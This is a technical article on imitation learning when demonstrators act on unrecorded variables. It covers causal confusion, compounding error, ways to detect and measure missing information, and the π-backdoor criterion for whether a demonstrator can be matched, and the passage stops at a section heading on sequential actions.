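# Safety and Robustness of Policies Learned from Demonstrations with Unobserved Confounders

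## How learning from demonstrations works and why hidden inputs break it

Learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, means training a controller on records of someone else doing the task. Widrow and Smith did this in 1964, and engineers have since applied it to cars, helicopters, robot arms and video games. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the usual reason for its popularity, which is that in many tasks the right behaviour is easy to demonstrate but hard to capture in a numerical score. For example, most people can demonstrate a motorway merge, but hardly anyone could specify how to score one.

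Learning from demonstrations assumes that the record includes everything the person acted on, but in practice it often doesn't. Drivers respond to brake lights too small for the camera to pick up, nurses to a patient's pallor, and plant operators to the sound of a pump. When such an input is missing, a policy can reproduce the recorded behaviour exactly and still perform badly, no matter how many hours of records it is trained on.

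### Policies, demonstrations and two ways of learning

At each moment, a system is in some state s, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars. The controller picks an action a, such as braking or accelerating, and the state changes. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward measures how well things go, but the data used in imitation learning usually omit it. The demonstrator is the person or system whose states and actions are recorded, and the learner is the policy trained on that record. Much of the literature uses the terms "expert" and "imitator" instead.

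Behaviour cloning treats learning from demonstrations as an ordinary prediction problem, in which the learner predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. The simplest version picks the candidate policy that disagrees least often with the recorded actions. Inverse reinforcement learning, as the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes it, first tries to infer the objective that the demonstrator is optimising, then finds a policy that does well on that objective. With this method, a learner that estimates the reward well may outperform a demonstrator who pursued it poorly. According to Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, the guarantees for both methods depend on one condition, that the demonstrator's inputs match those available to the learner.

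An unobserved confounder is any unrecorded variable that influences both the demonstrator's action and the later states or outcomes. It can be a hidden input, which is information the demonstrator had and used, or hidden noise, which is a disturbance that neither the demonstrator nor the learner could see but that affected both the recorded states and the recorded actions. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the two because they do different damage. A hidden input would be useful to the learner, while hidden noise only adds false correlations to the data.

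### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Reasoning about a variable that is absent from the data requires a description of how the data arose. A structural causal model provides this description. It consists of four parts: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; variables V, which the model explains; a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from other variables; and a probability distribution over U. The matching causal diagram omits the formulas and shows only how the variables are connected. It has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the second variable's function takes the first as an argument, and a two-headed arrow between variables that share an unrecorded background cause.

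The demonstrator's behaviour is one of these functions. Without intervention, the model generates the observational distribution, and the recorded data are samples from it. Deploying a learner replaces the demonstrator's function with the policy π and leaves every other function unchanged. This replacement is written do(π), or do(x) when the action is fixed at x, and the modified model generates the interventional distribution.

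Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which recorded recovery rates make the worse treatment look better. Let U be a patient's age, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 and left out of the record because of privacy rules. A physician gives treatment 0 to patients with U of at least 0.8 and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if U is below 0.4, and patients on treatment 1 recover only if U is below 0.4 − Δ. With Δ = 0.2, nobody in the record who got treatment 0 recovers, because all of them are old, while 25% of those who got treatment 1 do. But giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients, and giving everyone treatment 1 would cure only 20%.

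da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, put the discrepancy into two lines, with R for the reward and u for the hidden variable:

E[R | s, a] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s)

Only the last factor differs, because seeing a physician choose treatment 0 provides evidence about the patient's age, while choosing the treatment oneself does not.

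Whether a clone does better or worse than the demonstrator depends on how well the demonstrator used the hidden variable. Cloning is dangerous when the demonstrator used it well. This physician used age badly, so a clone that gives treatment 1 to a random 80% of patients would cure 24%, compared with the physician's 20%.

### A tail light that the drone does not record

Researchers have used drones to film how people drive on highways, but Etesami and Geiger (2020), in *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, pointed out that such footage doesn't show indicator lights. In their example, the car in front signals, the car behind slows down, and the car in front then changes lane. An analyst with only the footage would conclude that the front car changes lane only when the rear car brakes, and hence that a self-driving car in the rear position can accelerate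 freely because the front car will stay in its lane. Acting on that conclusion can cause a crash.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning With Unobserved Confounders*, turned the scene into a problem of copying. Every variable is 0 or 1. Z stands for the recorded positions and speeds, L for the front car's tail light, X for the demonstrator's acceleration and Y for the reward. U is background variation, and Z and U are independent fair coin tosses. The symbol ⊕ is exclusive-or, which equals 1 when its two inputs differ, and ¬ turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The functions are:

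L ← Z ⊕ U

X ← Z ⊕ ¬L

Y ← X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

There are four equally likely cases.

| Z | U | L (not recorded) | Demonstrator's X | Demonstrator's Y | Y if X = 0 | Y if X = 1 | Clone's expected Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The driver earns 1 every time. The drone, however, records only Z and X, and for either value of Z the driver accelerates in exactly half the cases. A perfect clone therefore sets π(x | z) = P(x | z) = 0.5, choosing between the two actions at random. In each row one action earns 1 and the other earns 0, so the clone earns 0.5 on average.

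More footage would not fix this, because the clone already has the true value of P(x | z). It lacks the link between the driver's choice and the light, which the joint distribution of X and Z does not contain at any sample size. Substituting the first equation into the third gives Y = X ⊕ U, and Z carries no information about U, so every policy that reads only Z earns 0.5, however it was learned. Inverse reinforcement learning would therefore do no better here, even with the correct reward formula. Recording L would solve the problem, because the clone could then copy the rule X ← Z ⊕ ¬L.

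The example is deliberately extreme. On a real road, the front car's braking shows up in the recorded speeds a moment later, which restores some of the lost information and should make the gap smaller. A hidden input also does no harm of this kind when it affects the outcome only through the demonstrator's action. Zhang and colleagues show that without the arrow from L to Y, cloning from Z alone matches the driver.

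### Causal confusion

A policy can also fail when its input includes everything relevant. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same footage. One sees the full image, including a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes, and the other sees the image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the first drives badly despite having more information, because it has learned to brake when the lamp is on. Braking is what turns the lamp on, so when the network is driving, the lamp stays off and the network doesn't brake.

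A policy with this failure can do well on an open-loop test, which compares its predicted actions with a log of what the demonstrator did, but poorly on a closed-loop test, in which its actions affect what happens next. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and others from a near-photorealistic driving game, where one policy received the car's past path and another did not. The policy with the history had the better open-loop score (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, lower being better), but in closed loop it covered roughly half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). de Haan and colleagues found the same problem when they added the previous action to the observations in standard control tasks and Atari games. The policies given this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward as those without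 it or never reached it.

One remedy is to find out which recorded variables the demonstrator responded to. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, and the method trains one network that can act on any of these sets, with the other variables masked. It then tests the resulting policies, either by asking the demonstrator what to do in states where the policies disagree most, or by running them and comparing their rewards. The policy based on the best-scoring set is the one kept.

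Researchers disagree about whether to call this failure causal. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) object that the supposed confounder in these experiments, the previous state and action, is in the data. They argue that plain cloning would identify the true causes if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a flexible enough policy. They attribute the failure to limited data or too narrow a class of policies, made worse by feedback from the learner's own actions, but grant that a truly unobserved confounder would spoil the policy even with infinite data. Whatever the failure is called, this distinction usefully separates the dashboard lamp, which is in the learner's data, from the tail light, which is not.

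The problem persists under either name. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, list cars that fail to restart because they have learned that stopped cars stay stopped, policies that repeat their previous action, and robots that tie their movements to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Each has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. They study a small add-on network that learns from an operator's takeovers to correct a large frozen robot policy. They prove that if the add-on receives the frozen policy's action as an input, its task becomes equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, and they describe this as a shortcut that no amount of data removes. The theorem fits Spencer and colleagues' account better than that description suggests, because cloning from scratch is sound when data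 and capacity are plentiful. It fails here because the network is small and has only a handful of takeovers to learn from.

### Compounding error

Even a policy that relies on the right variables makes small mistakes. Each one can lead it into states the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to follow and makes larger mistakes. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) defines compounding error as the learner's trajectories ending up much further from the demonstrator's than its prediction error on the training data would suggest, typically by a factor that grows with the length of the task.

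Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε at each of T steps. One early error can spoil every step after it, so in the worst case the number of bad steps is on the order of T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, that is 1,000, or every step of the task. The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which runs the learner's policy, asks the demonstrator for the correct action in the states the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. If the policy can recover from a single error, DAgger reduces the number of bad steps to the order of Tε, or about one in the same example.

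Later theory has moved the worst case in both directions. Foster and colleagues prove that cloning need not get worse with the length of the task at all. Their result assumes that training penalises the logarithm of the probability given to each demonstrated action, that the total reward stays within a fixed range, and that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, as steering angles are, the error can grow exponentially with length, even in a stable system with a smooth and deterministic demonstrator, so long as the learner is smooth and deterministic too. The results do not contradict each other. The favourable one needs a very strict measure of agreement with the demonstrator to come out small, and with continuous actions a learner cannot achieve that. Simchowitz and colleagues also find ways out, among them demonstrations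 that cover a wider spread of states and policies that commit to several actions at a time. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains the appeal of such commitments: fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build on one another. (This "open-loop execution" is a way of acting, and has nothing to do with an open-loop test.)

### Why the remedies do not substitute for one another

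In the tail-light example, both DAgger and the search over sets of causes would return a policy that earns 0.5. DAgger would put the learner on the road and ask the driver for the right action in every state it reached. The driver can see the light and would answer correctly each time, but for any given Z the answers would still split evenly. The search can only switch recorded variables on and off, and L is not recorded. Progress requires recording the missing variable, inferring it from other recorded data, such as the history, or limiting the damage it can do.

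Dealing with the confounder does not stop errors from compounding. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simulated an ant-like robot in a maze with a hidden wind that disturbed both its movements and its compass. Methods that used every recorded variable, including the compass, almost never reached the goal. Cloning from only the variables that are safe to use recovered 88.9% of the demonstrator's success rate in a medium maze of about 300 steps, but 71.2% in a large maze of about 700, where the robot followed the demonstrated path at first and then drifted off it. It recovered only 30.8% on a maze task of more than 1,000 steps, but that task also used a humanoid instead of the ant, so length alone may not explain the whole drop.

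The failures can also make each other worse. When a demonstrator acts on a hidden input, no function of the recorded state can reproduce the demonstrator's policy, which breaks the assumption behind Foster and colleagues' reassuring result. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examined learners that copy a demonstrator who sees more of the state than they do. Cloning got markedly worse as tasks grew longer, and the paper suggests that the mismatch in views, more than a shortage of data, may be the underlying cause. A missing input can therefore look at first like ordinary drift in testing, and an engineer who responds by collecting more demonstrations of the same kind will be addressing the wrong problem.

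## Finding out what the demonstrator knew and the record omits

Missing inputs are easier to look for before training than to diagnose from a policy's failures. An engineer can list everything that might have influenced the demonstrator, recorded or not, and ask four questions about each item. Who saw it? Does it stay fixed throughout an episode (such as one drive or one hospital stay) or change? Does it affect the next state, the reward, or only the demonstrator's action? Will the learner have access to it once deployed?

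### Classifying each variable

The remedy depends first on who saw the variable. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate the hidden input at time t, uᵒ_t, from the hidden noise, uᵉ_t. With π_E for the demonstrator's policy, the recorded action is

a_t = π_E(s_t, uᵒ_t) + uᵉ_t

Both parts can influence the next state, but only the hidden input enters the reward.

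Their example is an analyst who wants to imitate how an airline prices tickets. The staff set a profit margin based on seasonal demand and upcoming events, which are hidden inputs because the dataset omits them. Prices also vary with operating costs that the staff don't know when they set the margin, and these costs are hidden noise. Higher costs both raise the price and lower the profit, which creates an unintended link between the two.

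In a simulation of this market, plain cloning earned little more than a random policy. Cloning from recent history did no better, even though that history contains clues about the season. A method that removed the noise but ignored the season did better, and one that handled both did best. An analyst who mistook operating costs for a hidden input would give the learner more history, which would not improve its policy.

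History can help reveal a hidden variable only if the variable lasts long enough. A patient's chronic illness affects the response to each dose, so evidence about it accumulates over a hospital stay. When a variable is drawn afresh at every step, past observations contain no information about its present value. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) uses different methods for "memoryless" confounders and for "global" ones, which last the whole episode. The airline's season falls in between because it drifts over about 30 steps. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the best method had to rely on history at least that old, and it lost nearly all its advantage over the method that ignored the season.

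A variable that affects only the action is not a confounder. For example, *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that judges gave longer juvenile sentences after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly, but a learner loses nothing of value by not seeing the football results.

The inventory should also cover recorded variables, because some of them can mislead the learner. In the maze that Tagor and colleagues simulated, the demonstrator could see which way the robot's body faced, while the learner had only a compass disturbed by wind. The compass reading correlated with the demonstrator's actions but did not affect them, so a learner could learn to turn right whenever the compass pointed east, and then steer into walls once the wind changed. The learner's inputs should therefore exclude the compass, even though it would be available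 in use.

Predictive power is a poor guide to which items in a long inventory should come first. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that the value of extra information is exactly the expected loss from keeping the action one would have chosen without it. Suppose treatment is the better choice whenever the probability of illness exceeds 1/6. A sign that raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9 improves the prediction but has no value for the decision, because the patient would be treated either way.

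The researchers compared five radiologists with an X-ray classifier on five conditions. When correct positives and correct negatives earned equal rewards, a radiologist's reading tended to have more decision value in cases where it added more predictive information (mean correlation of 0.477 across the 25 radiologist-condition pairings). When correct negatives earned five times as much as correct positives, the readings had no estimated decision value in 18 of the 25 pairings. The calculation covers single decisions and needs a known reward, so for demonstrations it can only support a rough ranking of inputs. The first inputs to investigate are those that would reverse a consequential action, as the tail light does in every row of the earlier example.

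### What the record can show by itself

When a record shows different actions at the same observation, there are at least three possible explanations: a hidden input, a random demonstrator, or several demonstrators with different habits. In the tail-light example, a driver who watched the light, a driver who tossed a coin, and an equal mix of two drivers with fixed, opposite habits would all produce the same even split for each value of Z. More generally, *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) points out that one usually cannot verify from a single dataset that hidden confounding is absent.

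Recorded outcomes make it possible to distinguish useful hidden information from randomness in human decisions. Alur and colleagues propose a test that pairs cases with identical or nearly identical records, then swaps the two decisions in each pair with probability one half, repeating the process many times. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than almost all the swapped versions do, they carried information that the record lacks.

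They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, using the nine inputs of a standard risk score as the record. Among 1,000 pairs with identical inputs, swapping the decisions to admit or discharge would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2 (p < 0.001). Yet the physicians were right only 55% of the time, against 79% for the most accurate cut-off on the score. A demonstrator can therefore perform worse than a simple rule and still be using something valuable that the rule lacks. (The physicians also had a reason for their errors: they admitted 99% of the patients who needed care, and the cut-off only 73%.)

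This test assumes, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge, that decisions don't affect outcomes. That is a serious limitation for control problems, since braking does affect whether a car crashes, and an action and an outcome may be linked simply because the action worked. Adding the reward to the tail-light record wouldn't help, because the driver always earns 1, leaving no variation to explain. A better target is a later event that the action can hardly influence, such as whether the car in front brakes a second later. Differences between sites can also trigger the test. If one hospital had sicker patients and admitted more readily, decisions would predict outcomes even if no physician used information beyond the nine inputs.

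### What interviews, sensors, other sites and randomisation add

An ordinary interview depends on demonstrators knowing their own reasons. In *Understanding How Clinicians Personalize Fluid and Vasopressor Decisions in Early Sepsis Management*, Munroe, Weinstein and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by randomly varying the details of written cases. They asked 550 US critical-care clinicians whether to give a patient with sepsis and low blood pressure more fluid, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), both or neither. The amount of fluid already given had the strongest influence, with 82.5% choosing to give more after one litre and 17.5% after five. The physical examination also mattered, as 66.9% would give fluid to a patient who looked dehydrated and 26.5% to one who looked overloaded. In free-text comments, 48 respondents asked for the patient's weight and 39 for bedside ultrasound.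 Only 4.9% of the clinicians invited took part, and they may choose differently at the bedside, but an engineer can use their answers to identify specific columns to look for in the data.

Extra sensors can record what demonstrators attend to without anyone having to ask them. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put eye-tracking glasses on physicians in a simulated ward and counted how often they looked at the chart, the monitor and the patient. They obtained usable data from only 19 of 38 physicians. Gaze also shows only where someone looked, which is weaker evidence that they used the information than a change in their decision would be.

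Records from several sites can be used to test for hidden confounding. Karlsson and Krijthe assume that the way a site chooses treatments and the way its patients respond vary independently across sites. An unrecorded variable that influences both treatment and outcome will make the two appear to shift together. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) fits models of treatment and outcome at each site, then tests whether their parameters are related. The assumption fails if, for example, a hospital changed its prescribing because its patients responded unusually.

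Recording who acted and where also helps identify differences in habit. *Hospital and Clinician Practice Variation in Cardiac Surgery* covers 198 clinicians at eight hospitals. Differences between hospitals accounted for 44.5% of the variation in vasopressor use, and differences between clinicians for 11.7%. These figures are unadjusted, so some of the variation between hospitals may be due to differences in their patients.

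The most direct check is to randomise the actions, so that chance selects them rather than a hidden variable. In the earlier example of the physician and the patients whose ages went unrecorded, a randomised trial on the same population would reverse the record's ranking of the two treatments. That would prove the record is missing something, but not that the missing variable is age. Where random actions would be dangerous, an engineer can instead randomise what the demonstrator sees, for example by blanking the tail light in half of a set of simulated scenes and comparing how drivers respond.

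### Estimating how much is missing

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much of the demonstrator's information is missing from the record, using only the demonstrations. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might imply that B is better and that the doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time. The data are equally consistent with the doctors choosing correctly every time, using information that the dataset omits. The researchers assume this second explanation and ask how little extra information would make the recorded actions look optimal.

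Their method, minimum-perturbation inverse reinforcement learning, gives each episode n a set of numbers z_n that stands in for whatever is missing. With x_nt for the recorded observation at time t and π* for the policy that is optimal under the learned reward, the objective is to

minimise Σ_n ‖z_n‖ subject to Σ_n,t ‖a_nt − π*(z_n, x_nt)‖ ≤ ζ

where ζ is the mismatch allowed between recorded and optimal actions. Setting every z_n to zero gives ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. At the other extreme, z_n could encode the whole sequence of actions and match it perfectly, which is why the objective penalises size.

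Size means nothing, however, until the scale is fixed. If the reward contained a product φz with φ free to vary, dividing z by ten and multiplying φ by ten would leave every decision unchanged while making the missing information look ten times smaller. Benac and colleagues therefore let z enter the reward only as a sum of bumps of fixed height:

r(z_n, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ_k κ(x, μ_k) · z_n,k,a

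Here r̄ is a base reward that all episodes share, and κ is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the centre μ_k and decreases with distance from it. Each coefficient raises or lowers the reward of one action in one region of the observations. The reported size is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, averaged over episodes.

Training has two phases. The first sets z to zero and fits the base reward, along with a critic that estimates the long-run value of each action, to explain as much of the behaviour as possible from the record. The second freezes the base reward and fits the coefficients, the centres and the critic, with a penalty on the size of z. Another penalty keeps the critic's values at z = 0 close to those from the first phase. Without it, the critic could learn to copy the actions the first phase left unexplained, and z would stay misleadingly small.

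The experiments used simulated navigation, a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, and records of 1,684 intensive-care stays in which clinicians treated low blood pressure. Accuracy is the share of recorded actions that the learned policy matches. For navigation, it includes only actions in regions where the hidden variable matters.

| Task | What the learner sees | Accuracy without z | Accuracy with z | Size of z |
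|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one choice | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two choices, one hidden variable | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two choices, two hidden variables | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy | All but one tissue measure | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy | Time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
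| Intensive care | 14 clinical variables and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The sizes change as they should. In navigation they follow the number of hidden variables rather than the number of choices, and in intensive care they barely change when uninformative variables are added. The accuracy gains are less impressive than they look, because with 30 bumps and four possible actions, each intensive-care stay has 120 coefficients fitted to its own actions, while the average stay contains only about 60 decisions.

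### Were the clinicians near-optimal?

The interpretation of z assumes that demonstrators acted near-optimally on what they knew, and the experiments do not test this. Festor and colleagues provide some evidence against it. They had 38 physicians prescribe fluid and vasopressor doses for the same six simulated sepsis patients, and the doses varied widely even though everyone had the same information. Before seeing any computer advice, physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases. Physicians are not usually asked for exact hourly doses, and the intensive-care study used only four broad actions, which should reduce disagreement. But in *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis*, clinicians reading the same case also disagreed about whether to give fluid at all.

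Disagreement does not prove that anyone chose badly. Munroe and colleagues note that trials comparing restricted fluid and early vasopressors with more generous fluid found no clear winner, so both choices may be near-optimal for many patients. Such disagreement still undermines the measurement, because z counts any mismatch in actions as missing information, even when the two treatments are equally good. The measurement requires that clinicians with the same information usually choose the same action, which is a stronger assumption than near-optimality.

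The 5.63 for intensive care therefore reflects both missing information and differences in habit, in unknown proportions. Comparisons on the same set of stays are more trustworthy, since the clinicians' habits are the same in each. The 14 clinical variables include neither the total fluid already given nor the examination findings that influenced Munroe and colleagues' respondents. Adding them and checking whether z shrinks would test both the method and the inventory.

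### Matching variables to remedies

Recording a missing variable is the best remedy whenever the learner can also have it in use. The table lists what to do otherwise.

| Kind of variable | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden input, fixed or slow to change | Chronic illness, seasonal demand | Give the policy a memory, so that it can infer the variable from the history |
| Hidden input, fast-changing | A brief tail-light signal | Check whether other recorded variables suffice to match the demonstrator; if not, bound the loss using a sensitivity parameter, an assumed limit on how strongly the variable shifted the demonstrator's choices |
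| Hidden noise affecting states and actions | Operating costs | Use instrumental-variable estimation, which relies on recorded variation unrelated to the noise |
| Recorded but misleading | The compass in the wind | Leave it out of the policy's inputs |
| Recorded in training but unavailable in use | A diagnosis entered after discharge | Leave it out of the policy's inputs and treat it as a hidden input |
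| Affects only the action | A football result | Ignore it |
| Identity of the demonstrator or site | Hospital prescribing habits | Record it, and model each demonstrator or site separately where habits differ |

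## Checking whether the demonstrator can be matched

Some hidden inputs, such as a tail light, change too fast for a policy to infer them from history. An engineer then needs to know whether the recorded variables are enough to match the demonstrator. The engineer can calculate this from a causal diagram before any training, and the same calculation shows which variables the learner should use as inputs.

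### Matching a reward that nobody recorded

Zhang and colleagues prove that when the record omits the reward, we cannot estimate what each candidate policy would earn, so we cannot choose the best policy by comparing estimates. From any model that fits the record, we can build two versions by changing only the function that produces the reward, so that the reward equals 0 with probability 0.1 in one version and 0.9 in the other. Both versions generate the same recorded data but give policies different values.

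In a small example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a driver accelerates (X = 1) in 90% of cases, the distance Y to the car in front equals X, and the reward is αY, where α is unknown. A policy that accelerates with probability p earns αp. The best policy is to always accelerate if α is positive and never accelerate if it is negative, but the record contains no evidence about α. Even so, a clone that accelerates 90% of the time earns 0.9α, the same as the driver, whatever α is.

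Imitability generalises this example. Given a diagram and a list of inputs available to the learner, the demonstrator's performance is imitable if the recorded distribution determines a policy π that satisfies

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every structural causal model that fits the diagram. In words, the reward has the same distribution whichever of the two acts. Because the whole distribution has to match, a policy that passes also has disasters exactly as often as the demonstrator does. It inherits the demonstrator's faults too, so the guarantee is worth only as much as the demonstrations.

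### Imitable and identifiable are separate properties

A policy's value is identifiable if the record and the diagram together determine it. Zhang and colleagues show that identifiability is neither necessary nor sufficient for matching the demonstrator.

Suppose the action X affects W, W affects the reward Y, and no hidden variable interferes. If Y is unrecorded, no policy's value is identifiable. The demonstrator's performance is still imitable, because

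P(y | do(π)) = Σ_x,w P(y | w) · P(w | x) · π(x)

and setting π(x) = P(x) turns the right side into P(y). The learner only has to choose each action as often as the demonstrator did.

Now add a hidden variable U that affects both X and Y, and suppose that Y is recorded. This is the front-door diagram, named after a formula that recovers the effect of the action despite U:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) · P(x′)

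The formula works because the action influences the reward only through W, which U does not affect directly. An analyst can therefore compute the value of every policy, but there may be no policy that matches the demonstrator. For example, let U be a fair coin toss, with X ← U, W ← X and Y ← U ⊕ ¬W. The demonstrator always gets a reward of 1, while a learner that cannot see U gets 0.5 on average under any policy.

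### The π-backdoor criterion

The problem in the front-door case is the path X ← U → Y, which links the action to the reward without being an effect of the action. A path can follow arrows in either direction. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a chain (→ V →) or a fork (← V →) blocks the path. A collider, where two arrows meet (→ V ←), blocks the path unless we condition on it or on anything it affects. For example, a robot's heading and the wind may be unrelated, but if the wind deflects the robot's compass, anyone who knows the compass reading can learn about one from the other.

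Zhang and colleagues call a set of variables **Z** π-backdoor admissible if the learner can observe all of them before acting and conditioning on **Z** blocks every path between X and Y once the arrows leaving X are deleted. They prove that the demonstrator's performance is imitable exactly when such a set exists. The policy that matches it is the clone that conditions only on **Z**, π(x | **z**) = P(x | **z**).

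The criterion is sufficient because, once **z** is known, seeing the demonstrator choose x provides no further evidence about hidden causes of the reward. Seeing x and setting x then have the same consequences, so

P(y) = Σ_x,**z** P(**z**) · P(x | **z**) · P(y | do(x), **z**)

and replacing P(x | **z**) with an identical π(x | **z**) changes nothing.

To show that the condition is necessary, Zhang and colleagues construct a counterexample for every diagram that fails it. They place hidden coin tosses along an unblocked path and make each variable the exclusive-or of its inputs. When the demonstrator acts, every coin reaches the reward by two routes and cancels out, so the reward is constant. Replacing the demonstrator with the learner cuts one of those routes. The reward then depends on a coin that the learner's inputs contain no information about, so the learner matches the demonstrator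 only half the time.

"Not imitable" therefore means only that the diagram cannot rule out such a case, not that a clone will do badly. In Tagor and colleagues' medium maze, for example, the robot's hidden orientation violates the condition, yet clones that ignored the compass nearly matched the demonstrator.

The highway diagram is small enough to check by hand. The positions and speeds Z affect the tail light L, the driver's acceleration X and the reward Y. The light affects X and Y, and X affects Y. Deleting the arrow from X to Y leaves four paths:

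| Path | After conditioning on Z |
|---|---|
| X ← Z → Y | Blocked |
| X ← Z → L → Y | Blocked |
| X ← L ← Z → Y | Blocked |
| X ← L → Y | Open |

Only L could block the fourth path, and the drone does not record L, so the driver is not imitable. Without the arrow from L to Y, the second and fourth paths disappear and Z blocks the other two, which is why cloning from Z then matches the driver.

However, a policy can match the demonstrator and still perform poorly. If the reward in this second diagram were Y ← X ⊕ Z, the driver from the original example and the clone would both earn 0.5 on average, while a policy that always chose X = ¬Z would earn 1.

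A hidden input is harmless if the recorded variables make up for it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns, which a camera cannot record. If the horns depend only on the surrounding cars and the cameras show all of those cars, the learner can work out what the driver would have heard and match the driver perfectly. In this example, removing the side camera reduces the learner's expected reward from 1 to 0.5.

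Extra inputs can also make imitation worse. Zhang and colleagues added the braking W of a car on the left to the highway record. W depends on the front car's tail light L and on the weather, which also affects the reward Y. W is therefore a collider on the path X ← L → W ← weather → Y. In simulations, a clone that read only Z almost matched the driver's reward distribution, with absolute differences in probability summing to 0.0018. For a clone that read both Z and W, the sum was 0.2937.

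For a single action, one test is enough to determine whether any set passes, which avoids the slow work of checking every possible set. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, prove that if any set passes, so does the set of all available variables that directly or indirectly affect the action or the reward.

### When the data permit a match that the diagram does not

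A diagram fits many models, and the recorded probabilities rule most of them out. Zhang and colleagues exploit this when the record contains a surrogate, which is a variable S that carries the action's whole influence on the reward. A company's sales might be a surrogate for its profit, for example. Any policy that reproduces the distribution of S also reproduces the distribution of the reward, even if nobody recorded the reward. If the analyst can compute P(s | do(x)), the remaining step is to solve

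Σ_x π(x) · P(s | do(x)) = P(s)

Consider the front-door diagram again, with S as the recorded outcome:

X ← U_X ⊕ U_S

W ← X ⊕ U_W

S ← W ⊕ U_S

The hidden confounder U_S equals 1 with probability 0.9, and U_W equals 1 with probability 0.1. The front-door formula gives P(S = 1) = 0.82 if the learner always chooses X = 0, and 0.18 if it always chooses X = 1. Whether the learner can match the demonstrator depends on U_X, which governs how the demonstrator uses U_S.

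| Probability that U_X = 1 | Demonstrator's P(S = 1) | Policy that matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | Always choose X = 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | Choose X = 0 with probability 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.90 | None |

In the first row, copying the demonstrator's action frequencies would give only about 0.70, so the policy that matches the demonstrator's result must use different frequencies. In the last row, the demonstrator uses the hidden variable so well that no mixture of 0.82 and 0.18 can match its result.

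The method also works when W is complex. Zhang and colleagues replaced W with images of handwritten digits, trained a neural network to reproduce the recorded data, and searched for a policy in that model. The resulting policy's reward distribution was at a distance of 0.0634 from the demonstrator's, compared with 0.1900 for a policy that cloned the action frequencies. However, the answer to whether the demonstrator can be matched now depends on estimated probabilities, so it is subject to sampling and modelling error, unlike an answer derived from the diagram alone.

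### Several actions in sequence

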